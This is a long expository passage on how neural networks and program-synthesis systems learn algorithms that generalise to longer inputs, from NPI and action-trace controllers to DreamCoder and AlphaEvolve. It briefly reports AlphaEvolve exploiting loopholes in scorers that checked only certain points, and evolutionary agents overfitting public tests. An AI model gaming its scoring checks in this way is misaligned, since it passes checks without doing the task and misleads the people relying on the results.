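Scott Reed and Nando de Freitas introduced the Neural Programmer-Interpreter (NPI), also in 2015. Its training data are much richer, consisting of complete execution traces that include every call and return. The controller is an LSTM that chooses at every step which subprogram to call, or whether to return to the calling program. For addition, it works on a grid with a row for each of the two numbers, one for the carries and one for the answer, and it sees one cell per row.

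In the original traces, a program called ADD adds one column, shifts one place to the left and repeats this until the digits run out. The LSTM's hidden vector carries over from column to column, so it can come to depend on the number of columns. *Making Neural Programming Architectures Generalize via Recursion* (Cai, Shin and Song, 2017) keeps the network design but changes the traces so that ADD adds one column, shifts left and then calls itself. The NPI resets its hidden vector to zero at every call, so each column starts from the same state.

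The table compares networks trained on the two kinds of trace. Each score is the share of 30 random problems that the network solved. Topological sort orders the nodes of a directed graph so that every edge points forwards.

| Task | Training traces | Test size | Traces with loops | Recursive traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bubble sort | 100, lists of up to 2 numbers | 8 numbers | 0% | 100% |
| Quicksort | 4, lists of 5 numbers | 20 numbers | 30% | 100% |
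| Topological sort | 1, a graph of 5 nodes | 8 nodes | 0% | 100% |

The recursive networks also solved every problem at the largest sizes tested, 90 numbers for bubble sort and 70 for the other two tasks. Bubble sort has three loops, and a network whose traces made only one of them recursive still failed to sort any list of eight numbers.

On addition, 200 traces with at most three digits were enough for both versions to handle 5,000 digits, so testing could not distinguish them, but the recursive version could be proved correct. Within one recursive call, the controller receives only a short sequence of observations, and only finitely many such sequences are possible. Cai and colleagues listed them, built a set of problems that produces them all, and checked that the trained network made the right choice every time. Since any longer problem consists of the same calls, the network is correct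 at every size. They proved this for addition, topological sort, quicksort and a variant of bubble sort.

The proof depends on limiting the controller's input. In quicksort, for example, the controller receives the result of comparing two numbers rather than the numbers themselves. If it had to read handwritten digits, the proof might have to cover infinitely many cases. The designers also decide how to divide the task into subprograms and where to use recursion.

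Yan and colleagues' 2020 sorting network also recorded its progress outside the network, but only tests support its success on longer lists. Recent designs such as *Modular Neural Computer* (2026) explicitly aim for exact execution. This is harder to achieve by training when the data contain no subprograms or internal states.

### Gold's theorem

In 1967 E. Mark Gold studied a learner that receives examples of an unknown function one at a time and revises its guess after each. It learns a class of functions in the limit if, for every function in the class and every order of examples that eventually covers all inputs, it settles on a correct guess after finitely many mistakes. Gold proved that no algorithm can learn the class of all computable functions in this way from input-output examples alone.

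For any given learner, the proof constructs a function that the learner fails to learn. Suppose the inputs are 1, 2, 3 and so on, and each output is 0 or 1. At any point, the outputs could continue as all zeros, or as a single one followed by all zeros. These are different functions, so the learner must change its current guess on at least one of them to be right on both. An opponent simulates the learner on both continuations, follows whichever first makes it change its guess, and repeats the process from there. The resulting function is computable because a program can carry out this procedure, and the learner changes its guess on it infinitely often.

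Gold's theorem concerns a single method for learning every computable function, so it doesn't rule out learning addition from finished sums. *Learning Algorithms in the Limit* (Papazov and Flammarion, 2025) proves that input-output pairs are enough to learn all functions computable in polynomial time, which include schoolbook arithmetic. The method in the proof is useless in practice because it tries out Turing machines in order of size, and the number of machines grows faster than exponentially with the number of states. Gold's theorem is a good reason to want richer data for a general method, but it doesn't explain why ordinary networks fail on long sums.

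Papazov and Flammarion propose learning from richer data, which they call policy-trajectory observations, or action traces. An action trace resembles what a student sees when a teacher works at a blackboard. The student sees where the teacher is looking and what the teacher writes, but not what the teacher is thinking. Papazov and Flammarion prove that action traces are enough to learn any computable function in the limit, but that no algorithm can learn every machine from traces whose number and length grow only polynomially with the machine's number of states.

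### What an action trace contains

In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) aim for exact learning, which means recovering a rule that is correct on every possible input. The external memory is a two-dimensional grid without edges, with one symbol in each cell. A hand-written machine, the expert, starts at the first digit of a sum such as 1 + 1. At each step it reads its current cell, writes a symbol there, and moves one cell or stops.

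For 1 + 1, the expert takes 26 steps. It first scans the sum and writes a marker, a spare plus sign, in the row below the first number. Then it moves the second 1 across and adds it:

| Step | Reads | Writes | Moves | Expert's state (not in the trace) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | blank | down | Picking up a digit |
| 10 | blank | blank | left | Transporting a 1 |
| 11 | blank | blank | left | Transporting a 1 |
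| 12 | + | + | up | Transporting a 1 |
| 13 | 1 | 0 | left | Transporting a 1 |
| 14 | blank | 1 | down | Adding a carry |

If the digit had been 0, steps 10 to 12 would look the same, but step 13 would write 1 instead of 0. The controller therefore has to keep the digit's value in its hidden vector, although the trace has no label for it. When both numbers have 5,000 digits, the controller carries each digit across 5,001 columns before using it.

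This is less supervision than the NPI gets, because the traces contain no calls or returns. It is also less than in Hou and colleagues' Turing Programs, where the training text includes the machine's states.

### A controller without activation functions

The main controller is a differentiable finite-state transducer (DFST). It has a hidden vector h and three matrices for each symbol x:

$$h_{\text{new}}=A_x\,h_{\text{old}},\qquad \text{write scores}=B_x\,h_{\text{old}},\qquad \text{move scores}=C_x\,h_{\text{old}}$$

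The matrix A updates the hidden vector, B scores each symbol the controller could write, and C scores each move. The controller takes the symbol and the move with the highest scores. The update is multilinear, meaning the result is linear in each matrix and in the starting vector, with no activation function in between.

These multiplications can act as a table of rules. For example, h could have a single 1 among zeros, with the position of the 1 marking the current state. Position 3 could mean picking up a digit, position 4 transporting a 0 and position 5 transporting a 1. The matrix for the symbol 1 then moves the 1 in h from position 3 to position 5, and the matrix for the symbol 0 moves it to position 4. The matrix for the blank leaves positions 4 and 5 alone, so h keeps the digit's value while the controller transports it. In this way, a controller with a vector of d numbers can reproduce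 any machine with d states exactly, even with low-precision arithmetic. With the unlimited grid, such a controller can run any algorithm.

At each step, the controller predicts the expert's next write and move, and training minimises the squared error. The symbols the controller reads come from the recorded trace, so no gradient has to pass through the discrete grid. Because matrix multiplication is associative, different parts of a long trace can also be processed in parallel.

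### Millions of correct steps

Papazov and colleagues trained a DFST on each of four arithmetic tasks, giving it as many hidden numbers as the expert had states. The table's last column shows how many of nine training schedules passed the stricter test described below the table.

| Task | Expert's states | Training traces | Digits in training | Weights | Largest size passed | Successful schedules |
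|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary addition | 11 | 25 | up to 3 | 891 | 5,000 digits | 5 of 9 |
| Decimal addition | 19 | 250 | up to 3 | 8,227 | 5,000 digits | 5 of 9 |
| Binary multiplication | 32 | 100 | up to 5 | 5,280 | 1,000 digits | 3 of 9 |
| Decimal multiplication | 108 | 10,000 | up to 5 | 162,108 | 1,000 digits | 2 of 9 |

These are the largest sizes tested, and the controllers did not fail at them. For comparison, transformers can add numbers about two to seven times as long as those in training when the text is specially formatted.

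The easier test uses ten random pairs of numbers. The stricter one uses every pair in which each number repeats a single digit, such as 111…1 and 000…0, because the Neural GPU had failed on such inputs. All nine schedules for binary addition passed the easier test at 5,000 digits, but four failed the stricter one.

To pass a test, the network must match every one of the expert's writes and moves. Adding 111 and 111 takes 70 steps, while adding two 5,000-digit numbers made of ones takes 50,070,010. In these tests the network is fed the expert's recorded reads, but its own run would produce the same reads as long as every action matches. There is a small complication because the tests multiply matrices in parallel groups, and a step-by-step run can round differently.

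The multilinear form is not essential, since a plain recurrent network and a GRU trained on the same kind of traces also passed both binary tests. How well a model generalises can also depend unpredictably on when training stops. After 200,000 updates, one DFST handled random sums of 5,000 digits and repeated-digit sums of 2,630. After 300,000 updates these figures had fallen to 1,258 and 1,062, and after 400,000 both were at 5,000.

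### Learning an interpreter

Another controller learned to run other programs. Its expert is a universal machine with 15 states, which simulates any Turing machine whose rule table appears on the grid. Each row of the table lists a state and a symbol, then the next state, the symbol to write and the move. To simulate one step, the expert marks its place on the simulated tape, looks up the matching row, finds the next state's rows, and returns to the tape to write and move. The grid has three movable bookmarks that the machine can jump to, which shortens the distance it must move between table and tape.

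A DFST with 4,335 weights trained on 75 traces from five programs, with inputs of at most five symbols. It then ran ten programs correctly on inputs of 500 symbols. Five of the ten did not appear in training, including one that reverses its input and one that copies it. Two of the programs from training also had much larger rule tables than before. The longest run, of the copying program, took 15,316,822 steps.

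The controller succeeds on new programs because it learned rules for looking up a row, and these rules are the same for every table. A new program changes only the text on the grid. All three DFSTs trained for 500,000 updates passed all ten tasks, while those trained for half as long failed one or two.

### From a network to a proof

A controller that has taken 50 million correct steps may still get the next one wrong, and for controllers on an unlimited grid there is no general way to determine how much testing is enough. Papazov and colleagues prove that no algorithm can take any two such machines and compute an input length such that, if the machines agree on all inputs up to that length, they also agree on all longer ones. Given any program, one can build two machines that run it for n steps on an input of length n and behave differently only if it has halted by then. These machines agree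 on all inputs exactly when the program never halts, so computing a sufficient length and testing up to it would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

A proof therefore has to look inside the controller. The researchers first turn it into an ordinary table of rules:

1. They run the trained controller on sample inputs and record its hidden vectors.
2. They treat vectors that lie within a distance ε of each other, directly or through a chain of others, as one state.
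3. They read off which state follows which on each symbol, and merge states where one state and symbol lead to several successors.
4. If a merged state would have to take two different actions on the same symbol, they halve ε and start again.

This procedure never uses the expert's states, and it usually finds a machine different from the expert. For binary addition, it found one with 22 states, compared with the expert's 11. The proof matches the two machines by dividing the expert's run into phases, such as "transport a 1 to the marker". For each phase, it lists the extracted machine's possible states and checks that both machines write and move alike and enter matching phases. Binary addition has 27 phases and 50 checks, while decimal multiplication has 1,509 checks.

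The proof also has to show that these phases cover every sum. For addition, it relies on the fact that, after each round, the running total equals the first number plus the value of the digits of the second number that the expert has processed so far. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote the proofs, the researchers checked them, and a program verifies the finite lists of transitions. The proofs show that the extracted machines are correct for numbers of any length, and that the extracted interpreter correctly simulates every binary Turing machine on every nonempty binary input.

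### Whether the proof covers the network

The network's hidden vectors are real numbers, so it could still drift away from the extracted table on a long run. To carry the proof over, Papazov and colleagues assume that no further run, however long, would change the extracted machine. Their evidence is that the machine stopped changing as they added sample runs:

| Task | Sample runs | No change from run |
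|---|---|---|
| Binary addition | 100 | 4 |
| Universal machine | 100 | 23 |
| Binary multiplication | 100 | 42 |
| Decimal addition | 250 | 143 |
| Decimal multiplication | 2,000 | 1,870 |

For binary addition this is reasonable support. For decimal multiplication, the machine was still changing until the last 131 runs, which all used numbers of at most five digits. The tests on 1,000-digit numbers are separate evidence, though not proof, that the network does not drift.

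The cautious choice is to run the extracted machine instead of the network. This requires no assumption because the machine has only discrete states, like the executors that round after every step. The recursive NPI needs no extraction because its hidden vector runs only briefly before each reset.

### The softmax version

A second kind of controller, the softmax DFST, makes the table easier to read. Each column of its matrices gives the probability of each possible next state, write or move. After ordinary training, the researchers train the controller for 5,000 more updates with an added penalty, which for each column is 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities. The penalty is 0.18 for a column of 0.9 and 0.1, and zero for a column of 1 and 0. Its weight rises steadily until nearly all the probability in each column is on one entry. The researchers then keep the largest entry in each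 column as the rule.

Proofs for the resulting machines cover binary addition, binary multiplication and the universal machine. With the five from the first method, this makes eight. The assumption that links these machines to their networks is also more precise. At every step of every run, the hidden vector may differ from the exact marker of the state by at most ε in total. The condition is

$$\varepsilon+2\rho<\mu$$

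where ρ is the largest rounding error in a score and μ is the smallest lead that the right action has over its best rival. Sharp columns make μ nearly 1 but don't guarantee a small ε. In the two arithmetic controllers, each column misplaces up to 0.00000012 of its probability. If every step misplaced that much and none of it flowed back, the vector could be completely wrong after about eight million steps.

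The researchers could not get a softmax controller to fit even a very small training set for decimal arithmetic, so the failure was in training rather than in generalising to longer numbers. The probabilities moved to 0 or 1 early in training, where softmax is almost flat, and the gradients vanished. The decimal proofs therefore depend entirely on grouping hidden vectors by distance.

### Wrong rules that fit every trace

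A controller can fit the training traces without learning an algorithm that works on longer inputs. Papazov and colleagues built a 14-state addition machine that counts the digits of the first number as it scans them. It behaves exactly like the 11-state expert for up to three digits but stops when it reaches a fourth. On 1111 + 1, it leaves the sum untouched, while the expert goes on to write 10000. Even training on all 196 pairs of binary numbers with at most three digits each, counting leading zeros, would not distinguish the two machines. A similar multiplication machine with 38 states, six more than its expert, stops at the sixth digit.

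Many of the trained networks were large enough to express these rules but did not learn them. Softmax controllers with 22 or 33 hidden numbers can express the false adder, and those with 64 or 96 can express the false multiplier. For each task, five of the six larger configurations passed the strict test. Ordinary DFSTs with 14 and 17 hidden numbers also learned addition that worked at 5,000 digits.

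Training seems to favour the rule that keeps working, but the researchers do not establish why. The initial weights may be part of the reason. Each transition matrix of a DFST begins as the identity, which leaves the state unchanged, whereas a digit counter has to change state at every digit. Initialisation cannot be the whole explanation, because the plain recurrent network that learned addition started from a different kind of matrix. The preference is also unreliable, as the failed schedules show, although nobody has shown that those failures came from the constructed rules.

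### The expert behind the traces

For each task, the researchers wrote a program by hand, choosing the method, the layout on the grid, the working marks and the moves, and ran it to produce every trace. The controller had to discover only the program's internal states, which the programmer already knew. This is a circular way to obtain an adder, because it requires already having one. The adder is also slow, since the hand-written program's steps grow with the square of the number of digits.

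A random sample of traces may also never use some rule in the expert's table, which leaves the network with no evidence about that rule. The researchers have designed sets of examples that use every rule but have not yet trained networks on them. Even such a set would not exclude every wrong rule, as the false adder shows.

The approach would be more useful if the traces came from an expert whose program nobody had written down, such as a person working on paper. But an action trace includes reads as well as writes, so an observer would have to know which symbol the person was looking at before each action. Papazov and Flammarion argue that people are good at judging where others direct their attention. The finished page would not show where the person had looked.

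## Learning programs written as code

Papazov and colleagues had to extract a table of rules from a trained controller before they could prove anything about it. In program synthesis, the learner instead searches for an explicit program that fits a set of examples or earns a high score. A program with the right loop works on problems of every size, but the learner has to find it among a vast number of wrong programs, some of which fit every example.

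### Two programs that fit the same graphs

Suppose the examples are graphs of up to four nodes with their correct shortest distances, and the programming language has an instruction for one Bellman-Ford step. Two programs fit all the examples:

- Repeat the step 3 times.
- Repeat the step n − 1 times, where n is the number of nodes.

Both programs are right on every graph of this size, so more examples of that size can't distinguish them, as with the two-edge shortcut. On the earlier five-node graph, the first program gives E a distance of 10 instead of 8. Program searches usually prefer short programs, and here that favours the wrong one, because "3" is shorter than "n − 1".

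The other obstacle is the number of candidate programs. Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020) estimate in *DreamCoder* that the search work grows roughly as $b^d$, where d is the length of the program and b is the number of plausible choices at each point. With ten choices per point, there are 100,000 programs of length 5 and 10³² of length 32. A language with suitable operations makes the target program shorter, as the Bellman-Ford instruction does here. Before DreamCoder, most practical systems needed a hand-designed language of this kind and a search method tailored to it.

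### DreamCoder's growing library

DreamCoder learned part of its language. It started with general operations on lists and a set of training tasks, each with 15 pairs of inputs and outputs, and cycled through three phases:

1. **Wake:** the system searches for a program for each task, trying first the programs that a neural network rates as most likely.
2. **Abstraction:** it looks for pieces that the successful programs share and adds them to the language as new operations.
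3. **Dreaming:** it runs random programs to create new tasks, solves them, and trains the network on these solutions and on those from the wake phase.

For a task x and a library of operations L, the wake phase looks for the program ρ that maximises

$$P[x\mid\rho]\;P[\rho\mid L]$$

The first factor is 1 if the program reproduces all the examples and 0 otherwise. The second is larger for programs that are short in the current language. A new operation is therefore worth adding if it shortens the programs by more than the length of its own definition. For example, a program that doubles every number in a list and one that subtracts 1 from every number both apply some function to each element. DreamCoder turned this shared pattern into an operation, which programmers know as *map*. The pattern did not appear in the same form in both programs, so the system had to compare about 10¹⁴ equivalent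 ways of writing them. It did this with a compact data structure that took minutes to compute.

DreamCoder's library made a sorting program much easier to find. The system learned a function that filters a list, used it to write one that finds the maximum, and used that to write one that finds the nth largest number. A sorting program then needed only five function calls, and the search took less than ten minutes. Written in the original operations, the same program has 32 calls, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that a brute-force search for it would take more than 10⁷² years.

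On 108 text-editing problems from a competition, such as turning "Grace Hopper" into "G.H.", DreamCoder solved 3.7% before learning and 79.6% afterwards, with ten minutes per problem. With as much computing time as the competition allowed, it solved 84.3%, compared with 82.4% for the best competitor. DreamCoder could also start from a much poorer language, with little more than recursion and the basic list operations of 1959 Lisp, but it then took about five days on 64 processors to learn to solve 20 introductory programming exercises.

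### Language models that propose code

A large language model has already seen a great deal of code, so it can propose programs in an ordinary language such as Python. In *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (2025), the model proposes candidates from labelled examples, a separate program runs them, and the method keeps the one with the lowest error on held-out examples. From 200 examples, the method often recovered rules for parity, palindromes, nested brackets and prime numbers, and many of the programs worked on inputs far longer than those in training. Transformers trained on the same data usually fitted it but did not reliably handle longer inputs. Most of these are textbook rules that the language model had probably met as code, so the result is weaker evidence that the method can find unfamiliar ones.

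When program-writing networks fail, they mostly write programs that run but compute the wrong thing. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) reports that its model almost never wrote invalid code, and that many of its wrong programs gave answers numerically close to the right ones.

A system can also feed the scores back to the model and ask for improvements. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe such a system from Google DeepMind. The user supplies a simple starting program and a function that scores any program, and the system repeats four steps:

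1. It picks a parent program and a few others from a database.
2. A language model reads them, with their scores, and proposes changes to the parent's code.
3. The scoring function runs the new program, first on small tests. Only promising programs go on to harder ones.
4. The program and its score go into the database.

FunSearch, an earlier system, evolved single functions of up to 20 lines and needed millions of samples from small models. AlphaEvolve evolves files of up to hundreds of lines with thousands of samples from stronger models. AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than with Volker Strassen's 1969 algorithm. The saving carries over to larger matrices, because the entries can themselves be 4 × 4 blocks. Multiplying two 16 × 16 matrices this way takes 48² = 2,304 multiplications, compared with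 49² = 2,401 for Strassen's algorithm.

### One program for every size

Most of AlphaEvolve's mathematical results concern one size at a time, such as the best packing of 11 shapes. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tested the system on 67 problems and usually had it evolve search programs. Each program gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve the best object found so far, and it need not work at other sizes. In their generalizer mode, the program must instead build a solution for any size n, and it is scored on a range of sizes.

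One of these problems concerns Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction. The points have three whole-number coordinates that wrap around at a prime p, so there are p³ of them, and the aim is to use as few as possible. AlphaEvolve had to write one program for many primes, and its score was the average relative size of its sets. It found a construction with

$$\tfrac14p^3+\tfrac78p^2-\tfrac18$$

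points for every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. For p = 5, this is 53 of the 125 points. The leading terms match the best earlier construction, so the improvement is small.

Good scores on many primes don't prove that a program works for all primes. Georgiev and colleagues therefore had another AI system, Deep Think, derive formulas and proofs for such constructions. They compared the formulas with the actual set sizes for several primes. In one case, a third system, AlphaProof, turned the proof into a form that the proof checker Lean accepts. In four dimensions the proofs were too hard for AlphaProof, and the researchers checked them by hand.

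They also found that programs generalised better when they gave AlphaEvolve earlier solutions only for small n, which seemed to encourage simpler ideas. They had to design scoring functions carefully because the system sometimes exploited loopholes. For example, if a function had to be positive everywhere but the scorer checked only certain points, a program could score well with a function that was negative between those points.

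### What the searches of 2026 changed

By 2026 several open versions of this method existed. *CodeEvolve* (Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on 5 of 9 problems. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) applied evolutionary search to another construction problem, finding grids of zeros and ones that have as many ones as possible without containing a forbidden pattern. These searches, too, usually produce an object of a given size and not a procedure for all sizes.

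Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, studied how such searches make progress by recording 121 runs of four systems on 16 tasks, with 100 rounds per run. The most common change was adjusting a number in the code. Changing the program's structure or efficiency, or using another software library, was much rarer but more likely to raise the score. About 30% of the lines that the systems added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier. The final program was typically only four to six revisions away from the starting one, so most of the search went into branches that did not lead to the final program.

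Programs that scored higher on public tests did not always do better on hidden ones. Ten of the tasks came from programming contests with both kinds of test, and two of the four systems overfitted the public tests on at least 30% of the problems. On one problem, one system gained 1,606 rating points on the hidden tests, while another lost 1,610 although its public score had risen.

### Running code against reasoning in words

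Language models can also reason through a problem without running anything. Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, a June 2026 study, tested whether code helps because it is a clearer way to write down a method or because a computer executes it without errors. They compared three ways of answering the same question:

1. The model reasons in words and gives an answer.
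2. The model writes a Python program and works out by itself what the program would output.
3. Python runs that same program.

They tested six models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, on 1,113 problems from 40 tasks. The tasks came from CLRS-30, from a set of problems with no known fast exact algorithm, and from the researchers' own suite. They set the difficulty by the number of digits in arithmetic, the size of the table in dynamic programming, and the size of the constraint matrix in integer programming.

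| Tasks | Problems | Words | Code, simulated by the model | Code, run by Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 180 | 46.2% | 47.3% | 86.2% |
| Binary search | 35 | 22.4% | 28.6% | 32.9% |
| Selection and string matching in linear time | 135 | 4.8% | 5.0% | 7.5% |
| Scheduling, fast sorting, convex hulls | 68 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Tasks with quadratic running time | 297 | 10.3% | 10.5% | 38.9% |
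| Tasks with cubic running time | 37 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Problems with no known fast algorithm | 360 | 17.6% | 16.8% | 69.7% |
| All, including one spanning-tree problem | 1,113 | 17.2% | 17.4% | 48.8% |

Having the model write code made almost no difference to its accuracy unless Python ran the code. In 33.1% of cases, running the program gave the right answer and the model's own simulation did not, while the reverse happened in 1.6%. Both methods that relied on the model to work out the answer became less accurate as the problems grew, and running the code remained much more accurate than either.

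The zeros need a different explanation, since Python can sort a list with one call. Sorting answers in CLRS-30 are pointers, and the models probably misunderstood what to return. About 70% of the failed programs ran normally and gave a wrong answer, which fits this explanation. The overall figure of 48.8% therefore probably understates what running code can do.

The gap is also smaller for stronger models. On a subset of 350 problems, GPT-5.4 scored 43% when reasoning in words, 41% by simulation and 54% with Python. The newer GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of Mohsenvand's text problems without tools, but used far more computation than running a short program would.

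### Networks with a proof of what they compute

A program can also be a neural network. *Learning Programs as Neural Networks for Generalization and Reuse* (Hara and Watanabe, November 2026) trains small networks whose connections can switch on or off, so that training chooses the program's structure as well as its numbers. A finished network becomes a named function that later networks can call, much like an operation in DreamCoder's library. The system, Neural NP4G, learned 14 rules about families and graphs from examples with 10 to 40 people or nodes.

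A checker then tries to prove that each network computes the intended rule on every family or graph of the declared kind, whatever its size. It bounds the network's internal values for all possible inputs. In the network for "has a father", the output lies between −8.4355 and −8.4354 for a person without a father and between 15.3924 and 15.3925 for a person with one. A positive output means yes, so the network computes that rule. The checker can cover all sizes with a finite number of cases because the network combines values from neighbours with a maximum or with a count that stops at 8.

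The checker then compares the extracted rule with the target. For reachability within six edges, one network learned to check for a route of up to four edges, or a route of up to two followed by one of up to four. The target rule had the two parts in the opposite order, and the checker proved the two versions equivalent. Because the number of steps is fixed, the network works on graphs of any size but only detects routes of up to six edges.

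With ten training runs per task, 74 of 100 networks were proved correct on the main tasks and 22 of 40 on four supporting tasks. For six-edge reachability, only two of the ten runs succeeded. Testing alone would have missed the fault in two networks for counting a node's outgoing edges. They made no test errors, but their extracted rules required at least one node in the graph not to be red, so they fail on a graph where every node is red.

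In a separate experiment, Hara and Watanabe varied how strict the checker was. The task was to learn two simple rules about edges from one labelled three-node graph, and they used the counterexample from each rejected candidate in further training.

| Check | Networks accepted, of 20 | Accepted but wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Proof that the rule equals the target | 13 | 0 |
| Eight fixed graphs of four nodes | 17 | 2 |
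| General properties, such as symmetry | 20 | 12 |

The check for general properties is weak because a rule that always answers "yes" has all of them. The strict check is also limited, because the checker must already know the target rule. The designers also chose the operations and which earlier functions each network could use, and the proofs assume exact arithmetic rather than the rounded numbers computers use.

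### A language model that writes weights

The other November 2026 paper replaces training with weight-space programming, in which a language model reads and writes a network's weights directly, as in the earlier work by Bhattacharjee and colleagues. In *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra 210 kinds of task on small networks. The tasks were to build a network from a description, to repair, compress, merge or convert existing networks, or to answer questions about them. The model could write programs to analyse the weights, but it could not train or fit anything and could run the networks at most 50 times.

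Astra passed 1,218 of 1,461 attempts (83%), including all 448 in which the weights and task description alone determined the answer. Several of these involved computations too long to test. One task was to convert counting networks into another type, a GRU, and match every output for up to about a million steps, although each permitted run was limited to 4,096 steps. Astra passed all 40 attempts. Another task was to determine when the outputs of a network with six counters would repeat, which could take more than 10¹³ steps. Astra read the counters' periods from the weights and combined them using the same kind of arithmetic that shows that counters with periods of 4 and 6 repeat together after 12 steps. It passed all 20 attempts without running a network.

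Of the 243 failures, 241 involved networks whose weights came from training on data, and 228 depended on real data that Astra never saw. For example, Astra had to rewrite the last layer of a dog and cat classifier so that each new class combined two similar breeds. It averaged the two breeds' weights and failed all ten attempts. Suppose a photo of the first breed scores 10 for that breed, 2 for its partner and 7 for a rival class. The average is 6, so the classifier picks the rival class. Taking the larger of each pair of weights keeps the combined score at 10 or more, because the features in this network are never negative. This rule passed on eight of the ten networks, and Astra found it on its own once the task description mentioned that the features are never negative.

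GPT-6 Astra had not tested the averaged layers. In 163 of the 243 failures, it never ran a network, although it had runs available. A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, solved 29 of 30 tasks, compared with 13 for GPT-6 Astra. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani had picked the tasks where the older model did worst, so part of the difference is chance, but the gap is large enough to suggest that better models make fewer of these mistakes.

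### Inputs, languages and tests

The split in Astra's results matches a general limit of explicit programs. Like the built-in solvers described earlier, they need clean inputs, and no short program turns a photograph of terrain into edge lengths.

Language models have largely removed the need to design a special programming language, but programs in a less restricted language are harder to check. Neural NP4G can prove its networks correct only because its rules take a restricted form. Of its 44 unsuccessful attempts, 26 failed because the extracted rule contained something the checker's logic could not handle, such as a condition that an edge be absent. No general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary Python program is correct, so most systems that write Python rely on tests.

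Good tests take work to design. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts who used AlphaEvolve spent many months finding problem descriptions and scores that led it to valid solutions. Even large test inputs can miss errors. A breadth-first search program that stops after 20 steps would probably pass on all the shallow random graphs in SALSA-CLRS but fail on a chain of 22 nodes. Such a limit is easier to find in a program's code than in a network's weights. Checking code by reading it is practical for a sorting program with five function calls, but less so for the hundreds of lines that AlphaEvolve can produce. Georgiev and colleagues found the programs from its search mode hard to interpret.
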